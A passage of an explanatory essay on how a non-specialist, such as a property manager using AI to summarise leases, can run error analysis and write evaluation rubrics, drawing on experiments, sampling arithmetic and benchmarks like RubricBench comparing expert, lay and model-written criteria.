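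Everyone first outlined an article, with its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. The researchers randomly chose who could use AI. The AI was a tool made for IG, and published accounts of the experiment don't name the model behind it. IG executives scored the results from 1 to 5, and Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives these averages:

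| | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

With AI, all three groups produced outlines of about the same quality. The marketing specialists also matched the web analysts on the full article, but the technology specialists scored about half a point lower. Their articles scored 3.42 without AI, so AI hadn't improved their writing. (Rand gives 3.42 as their score with AI, which doesn't change the conclusion.) The researchers call this limit on AI's help the GenAI wall.

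*Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports that the technology specialists went wrong by treating the article as technical documentation, which should be short and direct. They cut what they saw as "marketing spin", shortened articles below the length that search engines favour, and deleted the lines inviting readers to take a next step. One data scientist said of the AI's suggestions, "I didn't fully understand what it was doing". He had added "random stuff" to make the article sound more like marketing.

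The acquaintances in Wu and colleagues' counselling study made the same kind of mistake when they rejected good reflections as parroting. In both cases, people without the relevant knowledge mistook a deliberate feature for a fault. Those at IG could also edit the text, so they removed the feature.

Harvard Business Review reports that many of the technology specialists simply copied and pasted the AI's text. Iavor Bojinov, one of the researchers, told the business publication Charter that people working in a field they don't understand are "just performing at the baseline of the model". Others may have made the draft worse by editing it, but the two explanations lead to different advice. If bad edits caused most of the shortfall, the technology specialists should have left the draft alone. If the unedited draft was itself worth about 3.4, the marketing specialists added half a point by improving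 it, and leaving it alone would not have helped the technology specialists. Scores for unedited drafts would show which explanation matters more.

The groups were also very small. Suppose half of each group had AI and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, a plausible spread on a five-point scale. The margin of error on the difference between six web analysts and 13 marketing specialists would be

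$$1.96 \times 0.7 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{13}} \approx 0.7$$

That is more than the half-point gap the researchers call a wall. So the finding that marketing specialists "matched" the experts means only that any difference was too small for this experiment to detect.

### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

A much larger experiment seems to show AI removing the boundaries between fields. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) reported on 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. The 2026 journal version, of the same title, reports 791 participants, 776 of them with complete data. Participants worked in commercial roles or in research and development, and each spent a day on a real problem from their own business unit. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair with someone from the other function,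 and with or without AI. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4, or GPT-4o in the July 2024 workshop.

Expert evaluators scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI. Compared with people working alone without AI, people working alone with it scored about 10% higher, and pairs without it scored about 6% higher. Among people who didn't use AI, R&D staff leaned towards technical ideas and commercial staff towards market-oriented ones, but this difference nearly disappeared among those who did.

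This narrowing concerns the ideas people proposed, and a commercial manager who submits a more technical idea with AI's help hasn't shown that she can tell whether it would work.

The experiment also compared people who regularly develop products with people who do so only occasionally. Working alone without AI, the two groups scored within 0.02 standard deviations of each other. AI raised the occasional developers' scores by 0.32 standard deviations and the regular developers' by 0.43. Occasional developers working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without AI that included at least one regular developer, and the researchers take this as evidence that AI can substitute for expertise. But without AI, the evaluators' scores showed almost no gap in expertise for AI to close.

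Participants had to come up with five ideas and choose one to develop, and those using AI were worse at choosing. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time and people with AI about 37% of the time, compared with 20% for picking at random. The AI users still ended up with better proposals, because all their ideas were better to begin with. The researchers suggest that the AI's agreeable manner may have made people less critical, or that people understood ideas less deeply when they hadn't worked them out themselves.

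### What explains the different results

One explanation is distance from the field. The Procter & Gamble participants had worked at the company for about 11 years on average, and even those from the other function knew the company's customers and what it wanted from a proposal. They resemble IG's marketing specialists, who also did well. No one in the Procter & Gamble experiment was as far from the work as a software developer writing marketing copy.

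The type of task also matters. Even the technology specialists matched the experts on IG's outlines, and an early product idea is more like an outline than a full article. An outline follows a template, so a newcomer can see whether the parts are there, but a full article takes many small decisions about tone and emphasis that depend on tacit knowledge. It is hard to tell which kind a task is from how difficult it looks. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with 758 knowledge workers at Boston Consulting Group, found that AI improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others that seemed about as difficult.

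Claude Code users also have the advantage that they can often run the result. When a program crashes, a novice can see that something is wrong, whereas an article without an invitation to the reader looks finished. This may be why people outside software did nearly as well as programmers. It can't explain why the IG and Procter & Gamble results differed, since nobody in either experiment could test the work before handing it in.

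These explanations fit the evidence, but the experiments also differed in their models, participants and measures of quality. Only the IG experiment varied both distance and type of task, and no experiment has varied all three factors together. The models in the IG and Procter & Gamble experiments are more than two years old, and Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall to move as AI improves. Better models should produce better unedited drafts, but uninformed editing would then do more harm because more of the draft would already be good.

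The property manager deals with rents, notices and repairs every week, so on those points she is like a marketing specialist writing a web article, but on the legal effect of a condition in a schedule she is more like the software developer. She can't run a lease to see whether it fails, so she has reason to be more cautious than the Claude Code results alone would suggest.

### What to learn first

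If much of the benefit comes from moving beyond novice level, a non-specialist should start with the knowledge that most improves her instructions and corrections. She probably shouldn't start by practicing with AI tools. IG's technology specialists were already good with such tools. At Procter & Gamble, only 38% of participants with AI used the researchers' recommended prompts, and the others did just as well.

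Someone directing AI work in an unfamiliar field first needs to know what the work is for. If the technology specialists had known that an IG article must attract search traffic and persuade readers to act, they would have had a reason to keep the passages they cut. Olga Pirog, who led AI work at IG, told Harvard Business Review that training should concentrate on what makes the writing good. The manager can start by asking who will rely on each summary and how a mistake would affect them. If her colleagues will use the summaries to predict which tenants may leave, the summaries should include anything that affects a tenant's right to leave, even if that makes them longer.

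Technical terms are useful mainly for looking things up. Lawyers call a right to end a lease early a break clause, and a manager who knows the term can look up how such clauses usually work and what conditions landlords attach to them. The AI may not need the term. Thorgeirsson and colleagues cite research by Lucchetti and colleagues on prompts by novice programmers, in which the information in a prompt, rather than its technical wording, predicted success. Replacing vague terms with precise ones had little effect unless the original word changed the meaning, as when a novice wrote "print" instead of "return". By the same reasoning, "check the whole lease for anything that could stop the tenant leaving in year five" should work about as well as a lawyer's phrasing, though the manager has to know that the question is worth asking.

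The most valuable thing to learn about an unfamiliar field is how work in it usually fails. Knowing that AI makes mistakes is not enough, because a person who doesn't know what those mistakes look like has nothing specific to check. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who build software by describing it to an AI, divided equally into non-developers, novices and professionals. The three groups had similar views of the code's strengths and weaknesses, but the only people who reported never checking it were non-developers. About 45% of professionals said they always checked it.

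The quickest way for the manager to learn about such failures may be to ask a property lawyer what trainees get wrong when they summarise leases. An answer such as "they read the break clause and miss the conditions in the schedules" would give her an instruction for the AI and something to look for in every summary. She can also study the subject with an AI system. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people who taught themselves a technical subject with AI performed better on average than those who used traditional resources. But an AI's explanation can contain the same omissions as its summaries, so it is safer to have the lawyer check the list of likely mistakes she compiles.

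The manager can also use Anthropic's third sign of expertise, who corrects whom, as a rough check on her own progress. If after 50 summaries she has corrected dates and sums but never a point about the tenant's rights, either the AI has made no legal mistakes or she still can't spot them. The lawyer can find out which by reading a few of the same summaries.

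## Collecting test cases and finding out what goes wrong

If the lawyer finds a legal mistake in a few summaries, the manager learns that she is missing something. To rely on the system for several hundred leases, she also needs to know what kinds of mistakes it makes and roughly how often. The usual way to find out is error analysis. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, call it the most important activity in evaluation. They have taught evaluation to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, and their advice is based on project experience rather than experiments.

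### Choosing the cases

The first step is to identify the decision that the evaluation has to inform. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) advises a small team to write down the system's purpose in plain terms. The manager might write, "Show which tenants could leave in the next two years, and what they must do first." By that standard, leaving out a condition on the right to leave is a serious fault, while leaving out a parking space hardly matters.

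Next she needs real leases, and she should have a spreadsheet pick them at random, because the ones already on her desk may not be typical. *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar's longer guide, also describes targeted methods, such as taking a few cases from each group of similar ones, picking extreme cases or following up complaints. These find more of the problems people already suspect but fewer of the others, so the guide recommends including some random cases in every batch. Complaints would be an especially poor guide here, because nobody complains about a missing condition until a tenant tries to leave.

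She could also have an AI invent leases, but *AI Evals* warns that language models often miss the structure and quirks of specialised documents such as legal filings. An invented lease would probably state the payment condition in the break clause, where a tidy drafter would put it, and the summary would then be correct.

A random sample will contain few of the rare cases that do the most harm when they go wrong, so the manager has to add some. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* suggests testing a summariser on a mix of real data and cases made by experts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from January 2026, recommends turning failures that users have reported into test cases. The manager's equivalent is her file of past disputes. Anthropic also recommends testing cases where a behaviour should not occur. When its staff built tests for web search in Claude, they included questions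 that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. The manager needs to include some leases with an unconditional right to leave, because otherwise an AI that attached a payment condition to every lease would pass.

She should keep the added cases apart from the random ones, because only the random ones can show how common a fault is.

### How many cases are enough

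Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a great start, because early changes to a system usually have large effects that a small set can detect. OpenAI suggests reviewing 50 to 100 outputs. In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) recommend about 100 varied cases.

Some arithmetic shows what these numbers buy. Suppose a fault occurs in a share $p$ of outputs. One random output is free of it with probability $1-p$, and $n$ random outputs are all free of it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that the sample contains the fault at least once is therefore

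$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Share of outputs with the fault | 20 cases | 50 cases | 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5% | 64% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 63% |

Twenty cases are enough to find common faults, but a fault that occurs in one summary out of a hundred will probably not appear even in 50.

If the manager knows where a fault is likely, she can find it with a much smaller sample. Suppose a quarter of the leases have a break clause, which lets the tenant leave early, and the AI omits a condition from 20% of the summaries of those leases, or 5% of all summaries. If she draws only from leases with a break clause, a sample of ten has an 89% chance of including the fault, nearly as good as a sample of 50 drawn from all the leases. She can find those leases with a text search, though she should ask the lawyer what other words drafters use for the same right.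 To estimate the rate for all her leases, she multiplies the result by a quarter.

All of this assumes that the reader recognises the fault on seeing it. If she recognises it only a share $d$ of the time, the chance that she finds it at least once is

$$1-(1-pd)^n$$

With $p$ at 5% and 50 cases, a reader who always recognises the fault has a 92% chance of finding it, and one who recognises it half the time has a 72% chance. When $d$ is zero, the chance is zero for any $n$. The manager's $d$ is close to zero for the condition hidden in the schedule, so if she has 300 leases, she could read every summary, including the 15 faulty ones, and find nothing wrong. A lawyer reading ten well-chosen summaries would be far more likely to find the fault.

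### Reading, grouping and counting

The manager should run the system as her office will use it, with the same instructions and scanned files. Results vary between runs, so one good summary of a difficult lease proves little. In Anthropic's example, a system that succeeds at a task 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only 42% of the time.

Then she reads the outputs and writes down, in her own words, whatever seems wrong. Husain and Shankar advise reading at least the first 30 outputs before letting an AI suggest faults, because its guesses can bias the reader. They also advise against starting with a detailed rubric. People checking a list tend to overlook what isn't on it, and their standards change as they read, a shift researchers call criteria drift.

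Anthropic recommends writing tests for a planned ability before the system has it. *AI Evals* generally advises against this because nobody can foresee how a language model will fail, but it makes an exception for rules that are clear in advance. The manager has some of those, such as "every date has a clause number". The disagreement matters little for her, because she couldn't write a test for the omitted condition until someone told her about it.

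Her notes should include faults the AI didn't cause. If a summary lacks a condition because the office never scanned the schedule, it still misstates the tenant's position. *AI Evals* recommends leaving causes until later, but she should keep the input file with each note so that someone can trace the cause. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work on products built with language models. Some had collected plenty of results they couldn't use, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the instructions, the documents the system had retrieved or the model itself.

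Grouping the notes into types can take more expertise than writing them. Suppose the manager has noted an old rent, a former tenant's name and an outdated cap on service charges. She might file these under money, names and charges. A lawyer might see that in all three cases the AI used the original lease and ignored a later amendment, so all three belong to one type and have the same remedy.

An AI can propose groups, but someone has to check them. *AI Evals* warns that a model might group "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" as login problems, though one concerns stability and the other speed. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool that updates its list of fault types as a person makes notes, then searches earlier outputs for each new type. Because the list comes from those notes, the tool has little information about types of fault the person hasn't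 noticed.

Next she counts each type of fault. The counts give only a rough estimate. If three of 50 summaries are faulty, that is 6%, but the true rate could be from about 2% to 16%. Even if she finds none in 50, the true rate could be nearly 6%, or about 17 leases out of 300. She should also weigh each count by how much harm the fault would do. A misspelt street name in ten summaries is less urgent than a missing condition in one.

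Husain and Shankar say to stop when new cases neither add a type of fault nor change an existing one, which qualitative researchers call theoretical saturation. A statistical estimate from Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives a rough check. The chance that the next fault is of a new type is about the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of faults seen. If four types have appeared only once among 40 faults, that chance is about 10%.

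For a non-specialist, though, the list also stops growing when she has found every type of fault she can recognise. The manager might reach that point after 60 summaries, with a list of wrong dates, miscopied sums and clumsy sentences but no legal faults. If the lawyer then reads some of the same summaries and adds a type, the list was incomplete.

### Where an expert's hour is worth most

Husain and Shankar say that a domain expert should take the notes. But *AI Evals* also encourages outsiders to start, because many faults in specialised products take no special knowledge to spot. For example, a chatbot may lose track of the conversation when a person sends several short text messages, or fail to ask a follow-up question when a request is obviously vague. So the manager can choose the leases, run the system, and fix the faults that are easy to see before the lawyer gets involved.

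She should then use the lawyer's hour to check summaries she has passed, since any errors she missed will be in those. Summaries of leases with a break clause are the best choice. At the rates assumed above, there is a 74% chance that at least one of six such summaries is missing a condition, provided she hasn't already caught any of these omissions.

A list of the lawyer's passes and fails would do little to help the manager find the next fault. *AI Evals* recommends a think-aloud session, in which the expert says what she is thinking while she reviews a handful of outputs. The manager should also watch where the lawyer looks. If the lawyer reads the break clause and then turns to the schedules and definitions before looking at the summary, the manager has learned a way of checking that the lawyer might never have thought to mention. A think-aloud session is one of the few ways to uncover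 such tacit knowledge. When the lawyer turns a page without comment, the manager can ask what she is looking for, and at the end the manager can ask which common mistakes did not appear in any of the six summaries.

She also needs to press for detail. LeadDev's *How to evaluate AI performance when you have no domain expertise* (2024) describes how an engineer who knew nothing about psychology had to make sure that AI-written personality reports were sound. The system used GPT-4o, now an old model, and a 19,000-word prompt. He didn't accept general complaints such as "it's too verbose" and asked the psychologists for specific examples. He logged each one in a spreadsheet and asked what a better version would be. Some faults were formatting errors that simple rules could fix. He found the cause of others by going through the prompt with the psychologists line by line: it hadn't explained their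 terminology clearly.

The psychologists often said the system had got worse when nobody had changed it, because they had seen a few bad reports in a row. The engineer therefore ran each version of the prompt 10 to 30 times and compared the average number of faults.

He also built an AI judge to look for the faults the psychologists had identified. Their review time fell from a day a week to a day a month, and the number of faults per report fell by 62.5%. He sensibly tested the judge on reports that the psychologists had marked as faulty and then corrected. But the fault counts came from the judge, so the 62.5% covers only the kinds of fault it could find.

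### How teams divide the work

Most teams still depend on people to evaluate output. Of the 19 practitioners van der Maden and colleagues interviewed in 2025, 12 began with informal "vibe checks", trying the system and judging the answers by feel. Fifteen consulted domain experts throughout development, and only three were actively using AI judges. Seventeen collected feedback from users, but many doubted the value of a simple thumbs up or down. One, who worked on a legal product, explained that legal research can go wrong in very specific ways, and users can't indicate which one occurred with a thumbs up or down.

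Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed one team more closely in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*. For 12 weeks in the summer of 2025, a researcher worked alongside three developers at an American university who were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The developers wanted recordings of real consultations, but recording would have put the lecturers' trust at risk. They staged four conversations instead, but these needed too much cleaning up. Finally, they built a simulated lecturer, and 18 experts produced more than 130 dialogues by advising it over text.

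The developers first drafted criteria from online guides to good practice, but found the criteria too generic. Their project manager rated them "six out of 10" and guessed that expert help could raise them to about nine. The developers then revised the criteria in three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts. The experts also tried scoring the chatbot's answers, but reading whole conversations and justifying every score was too tedious. The developers took over the scoring, confident that they now had a reasonable sense of how the experts would judge. They also adjusted an AI judge until its rankings came closer to the human ones.

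That confidence may have been justified for ordinary cases. But the developers had learned the experts' standards from a few hours of discussion, and they were least likely to recognise faults that nobody had mentioned. They also tended to drop a criterion if nearly every answer passed it, because it didn't help them tell two models apart. The manager shouldn't do the same, because including every condition on the right to leave is still her most important criterion even if 95% of summaries meet it.

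The experts' complaints are useful for planning a session. Several found it hard to remember whether they were judging the chatbot or the criteria. One wanted the criteria in advance, and another wanted to change the wording and immediately see how the AI judge's scores changed. The written dialogues were tiring, and one expert could manage only two or three at a time. The manager can avoid much of this by sending the leases beforehand and asking the lawyer only to say what is wrong with each summary. Szymanski and colleagues studied a single team at one institution, so other experts may react differently. They also recommend think-aloud sessions to capture reasoning that short written answers miss.

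### One authority or several

*How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), part of Husain and Shankar's guide, recommends that most small and medium-sized companies appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator" with the final say on quality. This prevents conflicting verdicts and prolonged discussion when experts disagree about what counts as a fault. If a team seems to need five experts to judge one interaction, its product may be too broad. The guide makes exceptions for larger organisations and those that work across several fields or cultures.

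A single authority gives consistent verdicts, but they may reflect only that person's view. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages. They used a detailed rubric and had practised together for 90 minutes, but still agreed poorly, with an intraclass correlation for a single rater between 0.09 and 0.30 on the eight criteria. They disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about replies on ADHD.

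The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether the AI had been clear about its limits. One gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5, while another gave only 3s, 4s and 5s. In interviews, the strict one wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. If either had been the only judge, the scores would have been consistent and nobody would have seen the disagreement. Averaging their scores would also have hidden it, and would have produced a standard that neither of them held.

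Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreement comes from different clinical philosophies and that better measurement can't remove it. Their case is strong for this criterion but may not extend to all expert judgement. They chose psychiatrists with different specialties and outlooks, and the scores typically deviated by only about half a point on the five-point scale. A narrower question also removes part of the dispute. Both psychiatrists could agree on whether a reply states that it comes from an AI, and whoever is responsible for the product can decide whether it should.

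Agreement is much higher in other fields. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether AI answers were correct, with an average kappa between 0.56 and 0.66 depending on the model. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts rated diagnoses and prescriptions, and the reliability of their averaged scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, compared with 0.22 to 0.56 for the three psychiatrists. Averaging more raters makes scores more reliable, but the Chinese medicine range would still be roughly 0.64 to 0.90 with three raters, though this agreement doesn't show that the treatments work.

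Anthropic defines a good test case as one on which two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict. This definition is useful for finding badly worded cases, but in a field where experts disagree, applying it strictly would remove many of the most serious cases, such as the replies about suicide.

A second lawyer can independently judge some of the same summaries to check whether one lawyer's judgment is enough. The two need to discuss only the summaries they disagree on. *AI Evals* recommends asking what rule would have settled each disagreement, adding that rule to the rubric and judging the affected summaries again. If few disagreements remain, one lawyer can judge alone from then on and record the reasons for any close decisions.

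Even then, the manager should decide what the page has to include. If the two lawyers still read a clause differently after discussing it, neither reading should become the correct answer for that test case. The AI should pass only if its summary tells the manager's colleagues that the clause is open to dispute.

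## Who should write the rubric and what each author leaves out

After error analysis, the manager has a list of faults, some she noticed and some the lawyer pointed out. To judge several hundred summaries by one standard, she has to turn the list into a rubric. She could write it herself, pay the lawyer to do it, or have an AI model do it in a few seconds. All three rubrics would look complete, but each would probably leave out something different.

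### What makes a criterion usable

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives four rules for writing a criterion. A criterion should test one requirement, state exactly what counts as a pass, need no outside reference to apply, and make sense without the other criteria. "The summary is accurate and easy to read" breaks the first two rules, because a summary can be accurate but hard to read, and two raters may disagree about what "easy" means.

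The rule about outside references is the hard one for a non-specialist to follow. "States every condition on the tenant's right to leave early" breaks it, because the rater has to find the conditions herself. For a particular lease, the lawyer could instead write "States that the tenant may leave in year five only if it has paid every sum due by the leaving date". A rater with no legal knowledge can apply that, because the lawyer has put her own knowledge into the wording. But it works for only one lease, which someone with legal knowledge has to read first.

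Specific criteria seem to be worth the effort of writing them. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI had physicians write separate criteria for each of 5,000 health conversations, with points for good advice and deductions for bad. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) had AI judges use these criteria to choose between a physician's answer and a deliberately poor one. The judges chose most accurately with criteria written for the particular question. Broader criteria often produced ties because both answers passed. This was an easy test, since a model had written the poor answers to satisfy criteria meant for other questions.

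A rubric's points need as much care as its wording. Dhole includes a rubric that the model Qwen3-14B wrote for a question from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit. All ten criteria describe good conduct, such as not playing down the urgency, but only five carry positive points. The other five, including the one on urgency, carry negative points, so a perfect answer would earn 17 points and lose 17. The manager could catch this kind of mistake without any medical or legal knowledge by checking that an ideal answer would get full marks.

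### Experts, lay people and models compared

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria for AI answers written by domain experts, lay people and models. The experts were five dietitians and five mathematics teachers, each working in their own field. The ten lay people had all once had help from a dietitian or a tutor, and the five models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Everyone worked on three tasks, writing criteria first from the prompt alone and again after reading three AI answers. The data are from August 2024, before the teaching chatbot experiment, so the models are long obsolete.

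The averages for some of the nutrition topics show what each group tended to leave out. The first number in each cell is the average number of criteria an author wrote before seeing any answers, and the second is the number they wrote or revised afterwards.

| | Dietitians | Lay people | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the diet | 1.2, then 2.0 | none | 1.2, then 0.2 |
| Asking follow-up questions | 2.6, then 0.6 | 0, then 0.4 | none |
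| Facts about the food | 5.0, then 4.2 | 5.4, then 2.4 | 10.0, then 6.4 |
| Being easy to understand | 0, then 4.2 | 0.6, then 1.8 | 1.2, then 0.4 |
| Visual layout | 0, then 1.4 | 1.8, then 1.6 | 0.4, then 0.2 |

The lay people wrote nothing about whether a diet was safe, even after reading the answers. They wanted prices, plain language and clear headings. The dietitians thought at once of safety and of questions to ask the client, but none mentioned readability until they had seen some answers.

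The models wrote plenty of criteria, but many just restated the prompt. On the weight-loss task, one model wrote that the answer should advise against "potentially harmful or unsustainable diet plans". A dietitian wrote that it should not include specific diets such as ketogenic diets or intermittent fasting. Both criteria have the same aim, but a lay rater can apply only the dietitian's. Criteria like the model's can make a rubric seem expert, but they leave the rater to make the expert judgments, in this case which diets are harmful.

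Experts and models sometimes wrote opposing criteria. One dietitian said that the answer should not use the term "glycemic index", while a model's criterion required it to explain how refined grains relate to that index. A teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step so that the student could try it, while a model's criterion required the remaining steps. In both cases the model's list required the answer to include more, which may well lead a non-specialist to prefer it.

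Each group had only five people per field, so the averages are rough. Szymanski and colleagues also didn't test whether any group's criteria led to better scores.

### RubricBench

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) tested this with 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. AI judges made the same choice three times: without a rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with a rubric written by people. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

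| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Seven judge models were each 22 to 28 points more accurate with a human-written rubric than with their own, and most gained about 27 points. Stronger judges gained nearly as much as weak ones. All seven models are now at least a generation old, and nobody has published the same comparison for the current leading models.

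One request in the set is to calculate the savings on 120,000 over 30 years, but it gives no interest rate. Under the human rubric, a good answer points out the missing rate and asks for it. The model's rubric rewarded correct arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%. The gap between results with human and model rubrics was widest on safety, where Gemini 3 Flash was right 25% of the time with its own rubrics and 91% of the time with human ones, because its own often failed to require a refusal.

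Using longer model-written rubrics, or more of them, didn't help. When GPT-4o-mini used 32 of its own rubrics instead of four, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two criteria picked at random from each human-written rubric, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric it wrote itself. If the lawyer has time to write only two criteria, they are still worth having.

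The choice of rubric affects human judges too. Two people judging 100 of the pairs chose the better answer 92% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini. Zhang and colleagues don't report how accurate the two were without a rubric, so Gemini's rubrics may have misled them or merely failed to help.

The 27-point gap probably overstates the problem for ordinary work. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs of answers, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. That explains how some judges could do worse than chance. The human rubrics were also unusually good. Two annotators drafted each one separately, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts and kept only what both supported, so a busy lawyer working alone may not do as well.

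The tasks also had little to do with law. General chat made up 36.5% of the set, coding 23.9%, and science and mathematics 23.8%, and the rest tested safety and instruction following. The nine annotators were practitioners and doctoral students, mostly from computing, and all had experience evaluating language models. Much of what they added concerned what the person asking would need, such as places to rest on a walking tour for elderly people. The manager can supply such criteria herself, because she knows how her colleagues will use the summaries. RubricBench therefore shows that models miss things that people notice, but it gives little evidence of how much a lawyer would add to the manager's list.

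### Attempts to close the gap

Since March, researchers have tried several ways to improve automatic rubrics. Dhole gave Qwen3-14B physicians' rubrics for the 20 HealthBench questions most similar to the one at hand. The share of physicians' criteria that the model missed fell from 56% to 41%, and the rank correlation between scores from its rubrics and scores from the physicians' rubrics rose from 0.43 to 0.55 (1 would mean the same order). But the model also repeated itself more. For example, it might award points for advising a transfer to hospital and then deduct points for failing to advise it, which counts one fact twice. The method still needs a library of expert rubrics, so it extends experts' work to more questions but doesn't replace it.

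Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, published in June, came much closer. They argue that models write poor rubrics because they describe what good answers have in common, when a useful criterion is one that separates two answers of similar quality. They took about 36,600 pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one, and asked a model what told the two apart. This produced a bank of roughly 1,000 criteria. For each new request, a small program picks six of them and calculates

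$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i w_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is positive if criterion $i$ favours the first answer and negative if it favours the second, $w_i$ is how much the criterion matters in general, and $\alpha_i$ is how relevant the criterion is to the request. The first answer wins if $F$ is above zero. Training adjusts $w$ and $\alpha$ until the answers people preferred tend to win, and new criteria come from the pairs the program still gets wrong or barely gets right.

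With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, this method was right on 82.8% of the RubricBench pairs, compared with 83.1% for human rubrics and 59.0% for the judge's own rubrics. Its accuracy depended heavily on the weights, falling to 64.3% when Sun and colleagues gave the six chosen criteria equal weight.

The result depends on those thousands of pairs marked by people. The pairs came from HelpSteer3, a dataset that also supplied some of RubricBench's examples. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the program had still been trained on similar requests. No such collection exists for lease summaries. Even on requests like those in its training data, the method did worse than human rubrics on safety, at 83.8% against 92.5%.

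A judge that already does well without a rubric can do worse with one it writes itself. Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-120B on three more general benchmarks, where it averaged 87.0% with no rubric, 87.2% with the learned criteria and 78.5% with its own rubrics.

Rubricon, from October, creates rubrics without collecting human preferences. A model drafts five rubrics, and the program tests them on sample answers from a strong model and a weak one. It keeps the draft whose criteria the strong model passes most often relative to the weak one. It then looks for gaps, partly by having a model write bad answers that might still score well, and removes criteria that seem to favour the weaker model. Across four benchmarks, rankings from the finished rubrics had an average correlation of 0.43 with rankings from expert rubrics, compared with 0.39 for the best rival method. On RubricBench, Rubricon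 chose correctly in 59.8% of the pairs where its scores for the two answers clearly differed.

Rubricon's method of choosing a draft has a weakness for the manager. If the strong and the weak model both overlook the payment condition in the schedule, a criterion about that condition doesn't separate them, so it doesn't help a draft get selected. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that human experts always review the finished rubrics.

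### Experts disagree and leave things out

Expert rubrics are the standard in most of these comparisons, but two experts will not write the same one. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, July 2026) introduces a benchmark built from business-school cases. To check the benchmark, three experienced case graders separately wrote rubrics for the same ten assignments. All three had the case, the question and the instructor's solution. Their rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and any two graders differed by 3.6 criteria on average.

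Each grader then used their own rubric to score the same AI answer. Only 47% of the pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other. One answer received scores ranging from 0% to 100%.

Patel and colleagues attribute the wider differences to how finely the graders divided the material and how strict they were about partial credit. If every criterion counts equally, a grader who splits the financial analysis into three criteria gives it three times the weight of a grader who covers it in one. The two might agree about what a good answer contains and still give very different scores. Ten assignments are too few to show how common this is, but a lawyer who writes eight criteria about break clauses and one about rent also gives break clauses more weight than rent, perhaps without noticing.

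Experts can also ask for too much. In Dhole's test, the physicians' own written answers earned an average of 37% of the available points under HealthBench's rubrics. The small AI judge that did the scoring may account for part of this, but Tkachenko and colleagues also found that these answers score poorly. One explanation is that physicians list everything worth mentioning when they write a rubric but include only some of it when they answer a patient. A lawyer's rubric for a one-page summary could similarly reward the AI for including every clause, even if that makes the summary tedious to read.

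Experts do not always follow the rules for usable criteria either. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded the chemistry section of one professional benchmark from their tests because its expert rubrics contained vague or hedged criteria and were inconsistent about how precise a number had to be. A careful non-specialist can find many such faults, since anyone can see that a criterion like "adequately addresses the break clause" is vague.

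### Before or after reading outputs

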